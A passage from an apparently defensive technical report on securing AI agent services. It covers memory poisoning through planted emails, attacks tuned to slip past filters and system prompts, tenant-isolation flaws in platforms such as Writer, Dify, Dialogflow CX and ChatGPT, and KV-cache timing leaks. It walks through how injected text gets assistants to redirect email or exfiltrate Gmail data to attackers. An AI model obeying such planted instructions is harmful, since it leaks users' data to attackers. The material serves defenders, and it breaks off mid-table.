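In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (July 2026) attacked office assistants that read incoming email automatically. In the main example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. When the user later asks it to email that colleague, the assistant retrieves the false address and sends the message to the attacker. The attacker needs no access to the memory store, and can use a public archive of office emails to reword the text until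 it closely matches common requests.

In tests of 16 scenarios on five memory agents and four models, the agents saved the attacker's content about 98% of the time on average and acted on it about 60% of the time. Injection filters did badly when the email made a polite false statement instead of giving an order. PromptArmor caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the polite statements, and DataFilter caught nothing. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in moderation tools tested on MINJA.

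The proposed defence, AM-Sentry, has a model score each candidate memory before the agent saves it. Ordinary code then applies fixed thresholds. The middle of its three settings rejects entries that seem useless, and also calculates

risk = type × (1 − origin).

The defense rejects any memory entry with a risk score of 0.6 or more. Risk is the entry's type score multiplied by one minus its origin score. Type runs from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and origin runs from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. The colleague's false address is contact information, which has a type score of 0.1, so its risk can't exceed 0.1 whoever sent it, and it passes. A refund rule from an untrusted email (origin 0.2), scored as a workflow (type 0.7), would have a risk of 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56 and also pass.

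The formula probably explains part of this setting's poor results. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it still admitted at least 70% of the poisoned memories.

The strictest setting uses a seven-item checklist and rejects any entry that scores badly on potential harm. A second model then looks for signs that hostile text manipulated the first. This cut the average admission rate for poisoned memories to 15% on three of the models, but the rate was still 77% on the small Llama 3.1 8B, so the policy needs a capable model as its judge.

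### In storage

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Changing even one character produces a different hash. If the program records a hash when it saves a memory and recalculates it later, it can detect whether someone has edited the entry in the database.

A hash can't reveal that an entry was false from the start. When the support agent saves the shopper's refund rule, the program calculates a correct hash of a false rule, and every later check succeeds. A digital signature has the same limit, because it proves only that the support agent wrote the entry. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, signatures alone stopped entries from an unregistered writer, but failed against both attacks in which the agent saved the malicious entry in the normal way.

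OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard* is an open-source tool that checks every read and write of an agent's memory. According to its project page, it keeps hashes of values that should never change, such as a user's ID, and looks for injection phrases, secrets, changes to protected fields, entries of unusual size, and rapid rewriting. It allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks an entry according to the company's own rules. It can also save snapshots of the memory and restore them. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reported in June 2026 that the tool is OWASP's reference implementation for ASI06, the entry on memory poisoning.

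These detectors would probably miss the false refund rule, which contains no command or secret. The project page for version 0.2.2 lists vector-store protection as a planned feature. Many agents keep their memory in vector stores, so a buyer should check whether the current version protects them.

The project page gives no test results. An online summary of Zorz's Help Net Security article gives a recall (the share of attacks caught) of 92.5% and a delay of 59 microseconds. The recall figure is hard to interpret without the list of attacks and the false alarm rate. Two comparisons of memory defences, one by Torres and colleagues and the other in *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), did not include the tool. A buyer should test the tool with plausible false facts as well as obvious injections.

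### At retrieval

AM-Sentry also uses a model to screen each memory that the agent retrieves. The model drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, contain instructions without a trusted source, or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. When this screen was combined with the strictest write policy, attacks succeeded in less than 12% of tests on average for three of the models, and in 20% for Llama.

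The agents lost little usefulness in these tests. Torres and colleagues had each agent process a simulated working week, then tested its recall and choice of tools. With the memory system A-Mem, the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models under the stricter settings. Llama also blocked many legitimate memories. Losses may be larger in real offices, because the team designed the simulated week itself and included only five days of email, meetings and calendar events.

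Another retrieval defence, A-MemGuard, looks for outliers in the reasoning that several related memories lead to. This requires enough genuine memories for the false one to stand out, and company A may have no other note about photos for small orders. When Jiang and colleagues retested A-MemGuard on agents with RAG memory, it cut the attack success rate only from 80% to 70% with Kimi K2.5. With GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 20% to 25%.

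### Before use

The last chance to stop an attack comes when the agent tries to act. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which an email plants a dormant instruction in an assistant's memory. When the user later discusses something sensitive, such as tax or health, the assistant emails the details to the attacker.

One tested defence marks a session as tainted once the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory. Anything the agent saves in a tainted session is also marked as tainted, and the agent cannot send email for the rest of that session.

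An attacker can steal data through a planted memory only if that memory is in the context when the agent sends an email. The agent saved the memory after reading the attacker's email, so it is tainted, and retrieving it taints the new session. The program therefore blocks the outgoing email. This proof assumes that the taint label is never lost between the attacker's email and the outgoing one.

Company A couldn't use this rule unchanged, because every session starts with a shopper's email, so the agent could never reply. Louck's defence is narrower and checks the source of the particular value behind an action, such as a payee or an amount. If the value comes from untrusted memory, the action needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's single-use approval for that exact action.

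Across eight models, laundering attacks succeeded in 68% of tests with no defence, 47% with a defence modelled on MemLineage, and 0% with Louck's check. Legitimate actions went through whenever trusted sources confirmed them. Otherwise, the user had to approve each one, which could take a lot of staff time at a busy retailer. The check covers only actions, so the support agent could still tell a shopper that no photo is needed.

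PerMIT, a defence by Jiang and colleagues, hides untrusted memories from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, searches the store and returns only a reference. A person or another model is shown the value's source and must approve the exact value before the main model can read it or pass it to a sensitive tool. Computer-checked proofs show that an untrusted value can't reach a sensitive tool without approval.

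The approver can still approve something false. With a language model as the approver, none of the Trojan Hippo attacks succeeded on any of four models. But attacks succeeded in at most 10% of tests even when the gate approved everything, so these tests provide little evidence about the approver's judgement. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, average success on ordinary tasks was 83% to 93% with a model as the approver, compared with 97% when the approver always decided correctly. Approvals also persist, so once the approver accepts an address for the email tool, the agent can use it there again for other tasks.

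### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers know how it works. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who were unaware of AM-Sentry. Ouyang and Hou have not yet studied attackers who probe the system, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested text tuned to fool the approver.

Das and colleagues tuned their attack to each defence. A program generated eight new versions of the hostile email per round, for up to 40 rounds, and kept the ones that worked best. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with RAG memory, after 100 ordinary sessions. Usefulness is the average success rate over seven kinds of task.

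| Defence | Attack success | Usefulness | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | None |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the agent's own earlier advice |
| Store nothing from sessions that read the inbox | 5% | 71% | Remembering anything from those sessions |
| Cut each stored entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Small losses across many tasks |
| Block sending in tainted sessions | 0% | 71% | Replying to email |

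Storing only the user's messages works here because the user is honest and the attacker writes from outside. It would not protect company A, whose users include the dishonest shopper.

Instructions to the model are less dependable. Pulipaka and colleagues automatically refined a system prompt that told assistants not to save memories planted in outside documents. With this prompt, Kimi K2.6 stored the false memory in 6.2% of tests, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker tuned the planted text against the prompt. GPT-5.5 rose from 1.2% to 15.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at zero. Marking outside text as untrusted, along with a simpler warning, held Kimi's rate at about 3% but left DeepSeek V4-Pro above 50%. A company therefore has to retest such a prompt whenever it changes models.

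Louck tested the defence against attackers who knew its design and put fake confirmations in the planted text. None succeeded, but these attacks were fairly weak. They worked on undefended agents in only 22% of tests, compared with 44% for the most obvious attacks. The defence ignores any claim in the text about where it came from, which is a better reason to expect it to hold than these results.

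### Recovering from a poisoned memory

An expiry date limits the harm from a false note even if nobody discovers the attack. In the earlier example with invented odds, the note had a 75% chance of causing harm at least once in five relevant sessions. If it expired after two relevant sessions, the chance would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 46%. A note based on an older one should inherit the older note's expiry date, or the agent could preserve the false rule past that date by rewriting it.

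Once staff find the rule, the supplier should first stop the agent from retrieving it. The supplier could then restore a snapshot, a copy of the memory from an earlier time. A snapshot from before the attack doesn't contain the false note or anything based on it, but restoring it also deletes every genuine note made since. The tests by Das and colleagues suggest that suppliers need to keep snapshots for a long time, because planted memories still worked after 100 ordinary sessions.

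Removing only the false note and the notes derived from it preserves more of the memory, but someone has to find them. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that records which agent wrote each memory and every later change, so an investigator can isolate everything one agent wrote. That would help if an attacker had taken over an agent, but it would not help company A much, because the same support agent writes all the notes, good and bad. The supplier would need to search by original source and follow the links from there.

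Those links also have to persist between sessions. In a test case in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent stores a document on one day and uses it in a report three days later. The tracking program saves its labels at the end of the first session and reloads them in the second, so it can connect the document to the report.

Company A also needs to know what the agent did with the false rule. The log should list every session that retrieved the rule, with the resulting refunds and replies. Staff can then review the refunds and correct any wrong advice.

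The supplier has to delete every copy of the note. A search index may keep the note's vector, and sometimes its text, after the original is deleted. Summaries may repeat the rule in other words, so the supplier has to delete them or regenerate them from clean sources. Restoring a backup would bring the note back unless the supplier keeps a list of deleted entries and applies it after every restore. The supplier can check the result by opening a new session and asking the agent whether a £40 order needs a photo.

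Investigators need some record of what the supplier deleted. MemLineage's log keeps the fingerprint of a deleted entry and adds a marker with the reason, so an attacker can't erase the evidence unnoticed. If the entry contained personal data, the company may have to erase its text and keep only the fingerprint.

### Can users protect themselves by reviewing memories?

Some assistants show users their stored memories, and a supplier may argue that users can find and delete the false ones. This is plausible for a short list of personal facts. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a planted memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. A user who doesn't recognize the address may well notice that memory.

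A planted preference for one brand of drink is much easier to miss, because it looks like something the user might once have said. Some systems also give the user nothing to review. Das and colleagues note that an attack on vector-based memory leaves no trace the user can inspect. Even when the user can read a list of memories, the agent may act on a false one before the user next opens the list.

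Review works even less well for a shared service. A shopper can't see company A's working notes. Staff might see the note "No photo needed under £50" with no sign that it came from a shopper, and would have to compare it with the policy. If the memory held 2,000 notes and each took 30 seconds to check, one full review would take almost 17 hours.

A supplier that relies on user review should test how well it works by planting harmless false memories in test accounts and measuring how many the users find and how long they take. Jiang and colleagues say they have not yet measured how much effort human review takes. For company A, it would be more practical to show staff only the new notes that could change a refund, each beside the shopper's original words and the current policy.

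## Keeping customers' data apart in shared agent services

A supplier that runs one agent service for many companies promises each of them that no other customer can read its data or influence its agent. Tenant isolation is the set of controls the supplier uses to keep that promise.

A service can break either promise while keeping the other. If company A's support agent quotes company B's internal notes to a shopper, B's data has leaked, but B's own agent still works as before. If a script from company B changes the refund limit that A's agent applies, A may lose money even though nobody has read its records.

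### Where isolation can fail

An agent service handles customers' data in at least seven places, and a supplier has to separate customers in each one.

| Place | How company B could read A's data | How company B could influence A's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | B steals the login session of someone at A | B changes A's settings while posing as that person |
| Document and vector stores | A search for B returns A's passages | B's documents shape the answers to A's shoppers |
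| Memories | A note about A's shopper turns up in a session for B | A's agent follows a rule saved for B |
| Connectors and credentials | B's agent opens A's order system with a shared credential | B's agent pays a refund from A's account |
| Code-execution environments | B's code reads files left by A's agent | B's code replaces a program that A's agent runs |
| Logs | B opens a record of A's conversations | B plants text in a log that A's agent later reads |
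| Customised models | A model trained on A's tickets repeats them to B | B's training data changes the answers to A's shoppers |

A missing ownership check can cause failures in several of these places. Dify is an open-source platform on which companies build AI applications. *DifyTap* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Zafran Labs found four flaws in it, three of which breached the separation between customers on Dify's cloud service. According to The Hacker News (2026), one flaw exposed uploaded documents from every tenant to anyone who had a file's identifier. Missing ownership checks also let an attacker redirect an application's messages and answers to the attacker's own logging service. This required an account, which anyone could register. Another flaw let users read files uploaded by others in their own tenant. A long random identifier is hard to guess, but it can leak through a link or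 a log, so the program still has to check who owns the file.

An agent's credentials can also give access across the boundary between a customer and the supplier. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, compromised one agent on Google's Vertex AI platform. The agent's default permissions gave the team privileged access to data in the customer's project, and to restricted software images and source code in a Google-run project. Google responded by documenting more clearly how the platform uses accounts and agents.

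No filter can remove one company's data from a model's weights, so customised models need a different remedy. The supplier should train a model for company A only on data that A has agreed to, and let only A's agents use it. If both retailers want a model trained on their combined tickets, each has to accept that the other's shoppers may see fragments of its tickets.

### How vector search ranks passages

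Isolation in document search is easy to get wrong, because the ranking depends on relevance and takes no account of ownership.

The retailers' shared index holds a vector for each passage, along with its text and company label. When a shopper writes about a cracked lamp, the database compares the question's vector q with the vector d of each passage, often by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

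The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts have similar meanings. The database returns the highest-scoring passages, for example the top ten. Large databases normally use an approximate index, which saves time by checking only the most promising groups of vectors.

Suppose company B sells far more lamps than A. B's page on cracked lamps might score 0.91 for this question, and A's general page on damaged goods only 0.84. Unless something else changes the results, a search for A's shopper will rank B's page first.

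Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. They define a secure search as one that returns only the set

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where D is all the documents, θ is a minimum relevance, and P is the policy that decides whether user u may read document d. The program has to apply P before the passages reach the model, because a model may repeat anything in its context. It can do so before or after the search, and the choice affects both the quality of the results and what they reveal.

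### A query for ten results

Suppose the support agent asks for the ten passages closest to the shopper's question. In the combined index, company A's ten best passages rank 3rd, 7th, 10th, 12th, 15th, 16th, 19th, 21st, 24th and 28th. The other 18 passages in the top 28 belong to company B.

| Method | A's passages that reach the agent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Search everything, then remove B's passages | 3rd, 7th and 10th | 3 |
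| Search only A's passages | All of those listed above | 10 |

Late filtering keeps B's text from A's agent, but it also loses seven passages that the agent was allowed to read. If the 12th passage contains A's rule on cracked glass, the agent answers without it.

The short list can also reveal information about other customers' data. As long as A has at least ten passages and the search sets no minimum score, a search of A's passages alone always returns ten. If a late-filtered search returns only three, the other seven of the ten closest passages belong to someone else. An employee of A could use this by searching for "price rise" with the names of several lamp makers. If most names return nine or ten passages and one returns two, another retailer probably has documents about that maker. The employee can't read them, but may still learn who a competitor buys from.

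Late filtering weakens the second promise too. When company B uploads several hundred pages about lamps, even with no intent to harm A, those pages push A's out of the top ten, and A's agent starts giving worse answers.

A common fix is to fetch extra candidates before filtering. Thirty would be enough for the query above. But if company A owns a share s of the passages that match a question about equally well, a search for n candidates returns only about n × s passages that company A can use. A small retailer with 1% of the matching passages would need about 1,000 candidates to end up with ten.

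Arceo and Narsing measured the loss in a test that fetched five times as many candidates as needed. With 100 passages in the store, the search found all the relevant permitted passages. With 1,000 it found 10% of them, and with 50,000 only 0.2%. The loss should be smaller when tenants write about different subjects, since most of the passages closest to a company's questions would then be its own. The search is harder when tenants have similar documents, such as two retailers with similar return policies.

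The table compares late filtering with the two main alternatives.

| Design | If a programmer forgets the tenant check | Quality of results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate index for each company | The search usually fails, because it has no index to open | Other companies' documents have no effect | The supplier has to run, update and back up every index |
| One index, filtered before the search | The search covers every company | Complete, if the database really filters first | The supplier needs a database that can do this efficiently |
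| One index, filtered after the search | The search covers every company | Valid passages go missing, and the gaps leave signals | Easy to add to an existing system, but extra candidates take time |

Separate indexes make mistakes easier to catch, because a query without an index name produces an error that someone will notice in testing. In a shared index, a query without a company filter still runs and returns plausible passages, some of them from the wrong company. A supplier with one large index can get similar protection by configuring the database to refuse any query that has no company label.

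Buyers should also test claims about early filtering. Some databases accept a filter with the query but apply it only after scanning an approximate index, which reintroduces the problem of missing results. A supplier can check for this by creating a small test company in an index full of similar documents from other customers, then counting how many results the test company's searches return.

### Where the company label should come from

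All three designs depend on searching the right company's data. The program could take the company's name from a field in the request, the model's output or the authenticated session, but only the session is a safe source.

The service should use the session record to determine which company a request belongs to, because the server creates that record after checking a password or a signed token, and neither the user nor the model can edit it. Anyone who can send a request can write "company B" in one of its fields, and a hostile email in the model's context can influence the arguments the model gives a tool. The search tool offered to the model should therefore have no argument for the company. The program around the model adds the company from the session after the model has written its query.

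Shoppers who write by email don't log in, so the system sets the session's company based on the address that received the email. A shopper who writes to company B's address gets B's service, which contains none of company A's data.

The same rule applies to work that runs after a conversation. For example, a background program that summarises a closed session and saves a note should copy the company from the session record. If it used the model to identify the company from the conversation, one mention of a competitor could cause the note to be saved under the wrong company.

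### OGX, an architecture for shared retrieval

Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat built these rules into OGX, an open-source server for AI applications formerly called Llama Stack. OGX protects retrieval in three layers. The server labels each document with its owner when someone uploads it. At search time it uses attribute-based access control, which compares the user's attributes, such as team or project, with the document's and refuses access unless a rule permits it. All tenants then share models, because only permitted text should reach them.

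OGX can also run the agent loop on the server, so a customer's software cannot skip a check. A later description of the system, *OGX* (2026), lists tenant checks on tool execution, stored conversation state and request routing, as well as on retrieval.

The test used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. In 300 queries, users asked about another tenant's subject. Without access control, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it, none did. A further 90 queries contained prompt injections. Without access control, 80% of them retrieved another tenant's data when the loop ran in the customer's software, and 62% when it ran on the server. Access control reduced both figures to zero.

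This last result is stronger than those of most injection defences because the filter doesn't process the prompt, so no wording can make it return company B's documents to company A. The injection may still succeed in other ways, such as by making the agent misuse company A's own data.

The zeros also depend on the login system matching each user to the right tenant, ownership labels never changing, the database applying its filters correctly, and nothing forbidden entering the model's context by another route. The test used a simple stand-in for the login system, so it does not show whether a real one would match users to tenants correctly. The threat model excludes dishonest staff at the supplier, a compromised server, and leaks through timing.

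| What was added | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Access control on search | About 19 milliseconds per search, of which 14 went on contacting the login server |
| Running the agent loop on the server | About 3 seconds per request |

The first delay is tiny compared with the three to seven seconds the commercial model took to answer, and Arceo and Narsing reasonably call it negligible. The second is long enough for a shopper to notice in a chat window. With access control on, requests averaged 6.9 seconds when the loop ran on the server and 3.9 seconds when it ran in the customer's software. Shoppers may notice less of the wait in practice, because most chat products show words as the model produces them, whereas the test delivered each answer only when it was complete.

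A company can avoid the extra three seconds by running the loop in its own software, and the measured leak rate was also zero in that setup. But that result holds only if the software always calls the protected search. If company B's staff can modify their copy, they can call an unprotected search instead. The supplier must therefore either run the loop itself or make sure no unprotected search exists.

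### WriteOut: stolen sessions at Writer

A service can safely take the company label from a session only while the right person controls that session. On 7 July 2026 the security company Sand Security disclosed WriteOut, a flaw that let attackers take over other people's sessions at Writer, which sells an AI platform to businesses. The attack had four steps.

1. The attacker created an agent in their own Writer account and shared a link to a live preview of it.
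2. Someone at another company, already signed in to Writer, clicked the link.
3. Writer's preview feature forwarded that person's session cookie, the string that proves a browser has logged in, to the sandbox that ran the preview.
4. The attacker took the cookie and used Writer as that person.

The attacker could then access the victim's private chats, documents, agent settings, connectors and stored credentials for models, openmatter wrote in *Industry Updates*. Sand Security said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News that a complete stranger could have used the flaw to take control of any company's Writer account.

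WriteOut crossed the boundary between customers and could have broken both promises, since anyone who controls an agent's settings controls the agent. The sandbox gave no protection because Writer's own software had put the secret, a cookie, inside it. Writer's fix included withholding that cookie from previews.

A perfect document filter would not have helped either, because the attacker's searches would have carried a valid session for the victim's company and the filter would have returned that company's documents. A supplier can limit the damage by requiring a fresh login before anyone views credentials or changes an agent's tools.

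OpenAI fixed a related flaw in ChatGPT that let malicious shared links run code in signed-in sessions and read private conversations, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). Shared links are a natural route for such attacks because they bring one customer's content into another customer's signed-in browser.

### Shared code environments

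Many agents write and run small programs, for example to add up a column of figures. Providers run this code in containers, which are meant to isolate each program from the rest of the system.

The risk predates most agent products. In April 2024 the cloud-security company Wiz reported that it had uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, a site where people share and run AI models. Loading the model ran Wiz's code on Hugging Face's servers, which might have let an attacker reach other customers' private models. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on fixes.

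A smaller problem in ChatGPT, fixed in May 2024, broke the separation between one user's agents but not between users. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* explained that each user had a separate container, but all the GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT) that a person used shared it. A GPT made by a stranger could therefore read or overwrite files that the user had given to another GPT.

### Dialogflow CX: one agent's code takes over the others

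Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer-service chatbots. Developers can add Code Blocks, short pieces of Python that run during a conversation. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) showed that a single Code Block could take control of other agents in the same Google Cloud project, which is a customer's grouping of cloud resources.

All agents with Code Blocks in a project shared one code environment, which Google managed. Their code could change system files in this environment, including the program that ran every Code Block. An attacker who could edit one agent could add a block that replaced this program with an altered version, which then ran whenever a user wrote to any agent that shared the environment. The altered program could read the conversation so far and send it to an outside server. It could also make the chatbot ask users to log in again, then collect the passwords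 they typed.

The attacker needed only permission to update playbooks (the instructions for a conversation), and that permission could be limited to a single agent. An administrator might well have granted it to a junior developer or a contractor without realising that it gave power over every agent in the project. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the attack did not involve the model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped it.

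The victim would also have struggled to notice the attack. The intruder could restore the original Code Block afterward so that the console looked normal, and Google's logs did not record the replaced file. The environment had open internet access, so data could leave even when the customer had set up Google's controls to prevent this.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and a complete fix in June. The news site Axios, which saw the findings before publication, also reported the patch in *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Varonis tested only in its own Google environment. It knew of no real attacks before the patch, but this is limited reassurance because the logs recorded so little. Varonis advises customers to check past playbook updates for unusual users, addresses or times.

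Varonis demonstrated a failure of isolation between agents in one project, not between Google's customers. But if the retailers' supplier had built A's and B's agents in a single Google project, Google would have treated both as one customer's, and someone allowed to edit B's agent could have read A's conversations. Before relying on a cloud company's isolation, a supplier needs to find out which unit it applies to, such as a project, and give each tenant a separate one.

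### The cross-account channel in ChatGPT

On 8 September 2026 the security company Check Point published an attack that passed commands and data between ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI ran each account's code in its own container, blocked direct internet access and stopped containers from contacting each other. But the containers sometimes had to install software, so they could all reach one internal package service.

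A container could attach a short text to an item in the service's catalogue, and any other container could read that text. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quoted Check Point calling the result "a shared clipboard". Data too long for one entry could be split across several.

To access a victim's account through the channel, the attacker also had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) listed three ways this could happen: the victim could paste in a hostile prompt, open a shared conversation that contained it, or use a custom GPT with the instruction hidden in its settings.

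1. The attacker left a command on the package service.
2. The victim asked ChatGPT an ordinary question.
3. Following the planted instruction, ChatGPT collected the command, carried it out with the victim's permissions and wrote the result back to the service.
4. ChatGPT answered the victim's question as usual, and the attacker's own session picked up the result.

Check Point's demonstration obtained email data from the victim's connected Gmail account. The only sign for the victim was a label beside the answer, and medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reported that the label appeared in the record only after ChatGPT had read the data. A notice that arrives after the theft helps an investigation but can't prevent it. Connecting fewer accounts would have reduced the possible loss, because the session could reach only what the victim had already connected.

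This attack crossed from one customer to another and broke both promises in a single reply. It also needed no outside server, so blocking all internet traffic from the containers would not have stopped it. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service involved, and the channel was already closed when Check Point finished its report.

The Gmail theft was a demonstration. Check Point also told medianet that activity from the same internal service later led to a real break-in at Hugging Face, though this doesn't show that anyone used the channel against ChatGPT's customers.

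Suppliers should identify everything that two tenants' containers can both write to and read from. Package services, caches, error reports and shared folders can all carry messages between tenants. If containers need a common service, it is safest to make it read-only, or at least to hide what each tenant writes from the others.

### Shared, partly shared and dedicated services

A supplier can reduce these risks by sharing less between tenants. For example, the Kubernetes software that installs OGX supports one copy for all tenants, a separate copy for each, or a mixture.

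| Deployment | What customers share | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Databases, code environments and model servers | Depends on a correct check in every program that touches customer data | Lowest, and new customers are easy to add |
| Partly shared | Usually the model servers and the login system | A missed filter in document search can't reach another company's index | Moderate, with more databases and credentials to manage |
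| Dedicated | Little beyond the supplier's staff, software updates and administration tools | An attack through one copy usually stays there | Highest, because machines sit idle when a customer is quiet |

Model servers account for much of the difference in cost. If N tenants each have their own copy of M models, the supplier runs N × M model services instead of M. For 50 retailers and two models, that is 100 services instead of two. Sharing cuts costs by less than a factor of fifty because the two shared services need more machines to handle everyone's requests, but it spares small retailers from paying for servers that sit idle most of the night.

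Giving each company its own copy of the service would probably have stopped WriteOut, because the attacker's copy would have held no sessions from other companies to steal. It would have stopped the ChatGPT channel only if each copy also had its own package service. In Dialogflow CX, an attacker could still have moved between one company's agents, because those agents would have shared an environment. Separate copies may also fall behind on security updates if the supplier has to install each update 50 times.

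Some separation costs very little. The retailers' payment tool currently holds credentials for both companies. The supplier could give each company its own credential and load only that one when a session starts, which takes some setup but no extra model servers. A refund agent that names the wrong company then can't pay from that company's account, because the session doesn't have the credential for it. The supplier could also give each retailer a separate index and code environment while still sharing the expensive model servers between them.

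Arceo and Narsing consider shared model servers safe as long as only permitted text enters each prompt. This prevents leaks through the model's answers, but one customer may still learn about another's prompts from how quickly the server responds.

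## Leaks through shared inference caches

The supplier runs both retailers' agents on the same model servers, which reuse work from earlier requests. This makes the service faster and cheaper, but it can let one customer learn that someone else recently sent a particular piece of text.

### What the KV cache stores

When a model processes a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter for the next one, and the values carry the information it takes from them. Generating each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it, so servers store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them each time.

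A token's key and value depend on that token and everything before it, but not on what follows. Two prompts that start with the same words therefore produce identical cache entries up to the first difference, and a server can reuse those entries even when the prompts come from different people. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of one user asking an "IT expert" how to install Windows and a second asking how to install Linux, in otherwise identical words. The server has to process only the word "Linux" for the second user, but it could have reused nothing if the prompts had started with different words.

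Prefix reuse saves a lot of computation for agents because every request starts with the same system prompt and tool descriptions, which can run to thousands of tokens.

### How the server finds a match

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, cuts each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default. It gives each block a lookup key, which is a hash and has nothing to do with the keys inside the model. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, sets out the calculation:

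h₀ = H(tokens in block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

H is the hash function. Each lookup key includes the previous one, so a match on block 5 means blocks 0 to 4 match too. Changing one token changes the lookup key of its block and of every later block.

The server doesn't use the customer's identity to calculate the lookup keys. If companies A and B send the same first 160 tokens, the server gets the same ten keys for both, and it reuses the entries it computed for A when it serves B. B never sees A's text and gets the same answer it would have gotten without the cache, but the reply starts sooner.

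### What a fast reply reveals

Addagada measured the time to first token on an Nvidia A100. For a prompt with a 2,119-token opening, the server took 149.6 milliseconds when it had to process the whole prompt and 32.8 milliseconds when it had already cached the opening. With a 1,447-token opening, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds.

Suppose the supplier gives both retailers the same form for checking suspicious returns. When an employee enters a shopper's phone number, the program sends the model the number, followed by 2,000 tokens of instructions that are the same for both companies. An employee of company B wants to know whether company A has been checking a certain shopper, so they enter that shopper's number in B's form. The timings below are invented.

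| Number entered | What the server can reuse | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| One that company A checked a few minutes ago | The number and all the instructions after it | 35 ms |
| One that nobody has checked recently | Nothing | 150 ms |

A fast reply means someone else recently checked the same number. Only two retailers use the service, and no colleague at B could have run the check, so A must have. The employee can't read A's notes on the shopper, but the fact that A ran a check may itself be confidential.

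The employee can reliably test each number only once. The test itself puts the number in the cache, so until the server clears that entry, a repeat would be fast whether or not the number was there before the first test.

The order of the prompt also matters. If the number came after the instructions, a correct guess would save the server only about one block of work, or less than a millisecond at the speed Addagada measured, which is hard to detect. A form that puts private details first produces the clearest signal. Moving them to the end is a simple improvement that also lets the server reuse the instructions for everyone.

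### Guessing a field or a sentence

The employee knew everything in the prompt except one field. Guessing free text is much harder. In Addagada's example, the model has a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, so an unknown block of 16 tokens has 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, possible contents. An eight-digit account number has only 10⁸ possible values, or 10⁴ to 10⁶ if the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch, and checking one particular number takes a single request.

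An attacker sending one request per second would need about three years to try every eight-digit number, but just over eight minutes to check a list of 500 known customers. Cache entries often last only minutes, so checking a list is the more realistic attack. Larger blocks don't prevent it, because the attacker already knows the rest of the block.

Free text is easier to guess if the server matches prompts one token at a time, as the open-source program SGLang does. The attacker can then confirm each token before guessing the next. For 16 tokens, that takes at most 16 × 152,000 guesses, or about 2.4 million, instead of 10⁸³. Using a language model to suggest likely next words reduces the number much further.

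### The first attacks

Two teams reported such attacks to SGLang's developers within the same week in September 2024. Wu and colleagues' attack, PromptPeek, relies on the order of replies rather than their timing. SGLang could move requests with the longest cached opening to the front of the queue, so it answered a correct guess before wrong ones. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, PromptPeek fully or partly recovered users' input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the template, and in 95% when the attacker had no background knowledge. In one test with a known template, the attack recovered a person's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

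*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that measures how long the first token of each reply takes to arrive. The attack recovered system prompts with an average accuracy of 89%, using about 111 requests per token. vLLM has since dropped the one-token cache blocks that this kind of attack relies on. According to Addagada, this change makes the attack impractical against free text in vLLM, but not against structured fields.

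Song and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them for any question with a similar meaning. For example, two differently worded requests for a comedy film may get the same stored answer. The researchers could tell whether such a cache held a match with 81% accuracy using one test and 95% using five.

### Busy servers hide the signal

Other users' requests can delay a reply by more than the cache speeds it up. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured this on a live vLLM server with real users. The average time difference between cached and uncached requests, divided by the spread of the timings, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two background programs began sending requests. Adding more programs had no statistically detectable effect.

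A larger experiment varied how much of the test time overlapped with background requests. The second column of the table gives the chance that a random cached request was faster than a random uncached one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The third gives the calculated chance that a majority vote over nine tests is correct.

| Overlap with background requests | Cached request was faster | Nine tests gave the right answer |
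|---|---|---|
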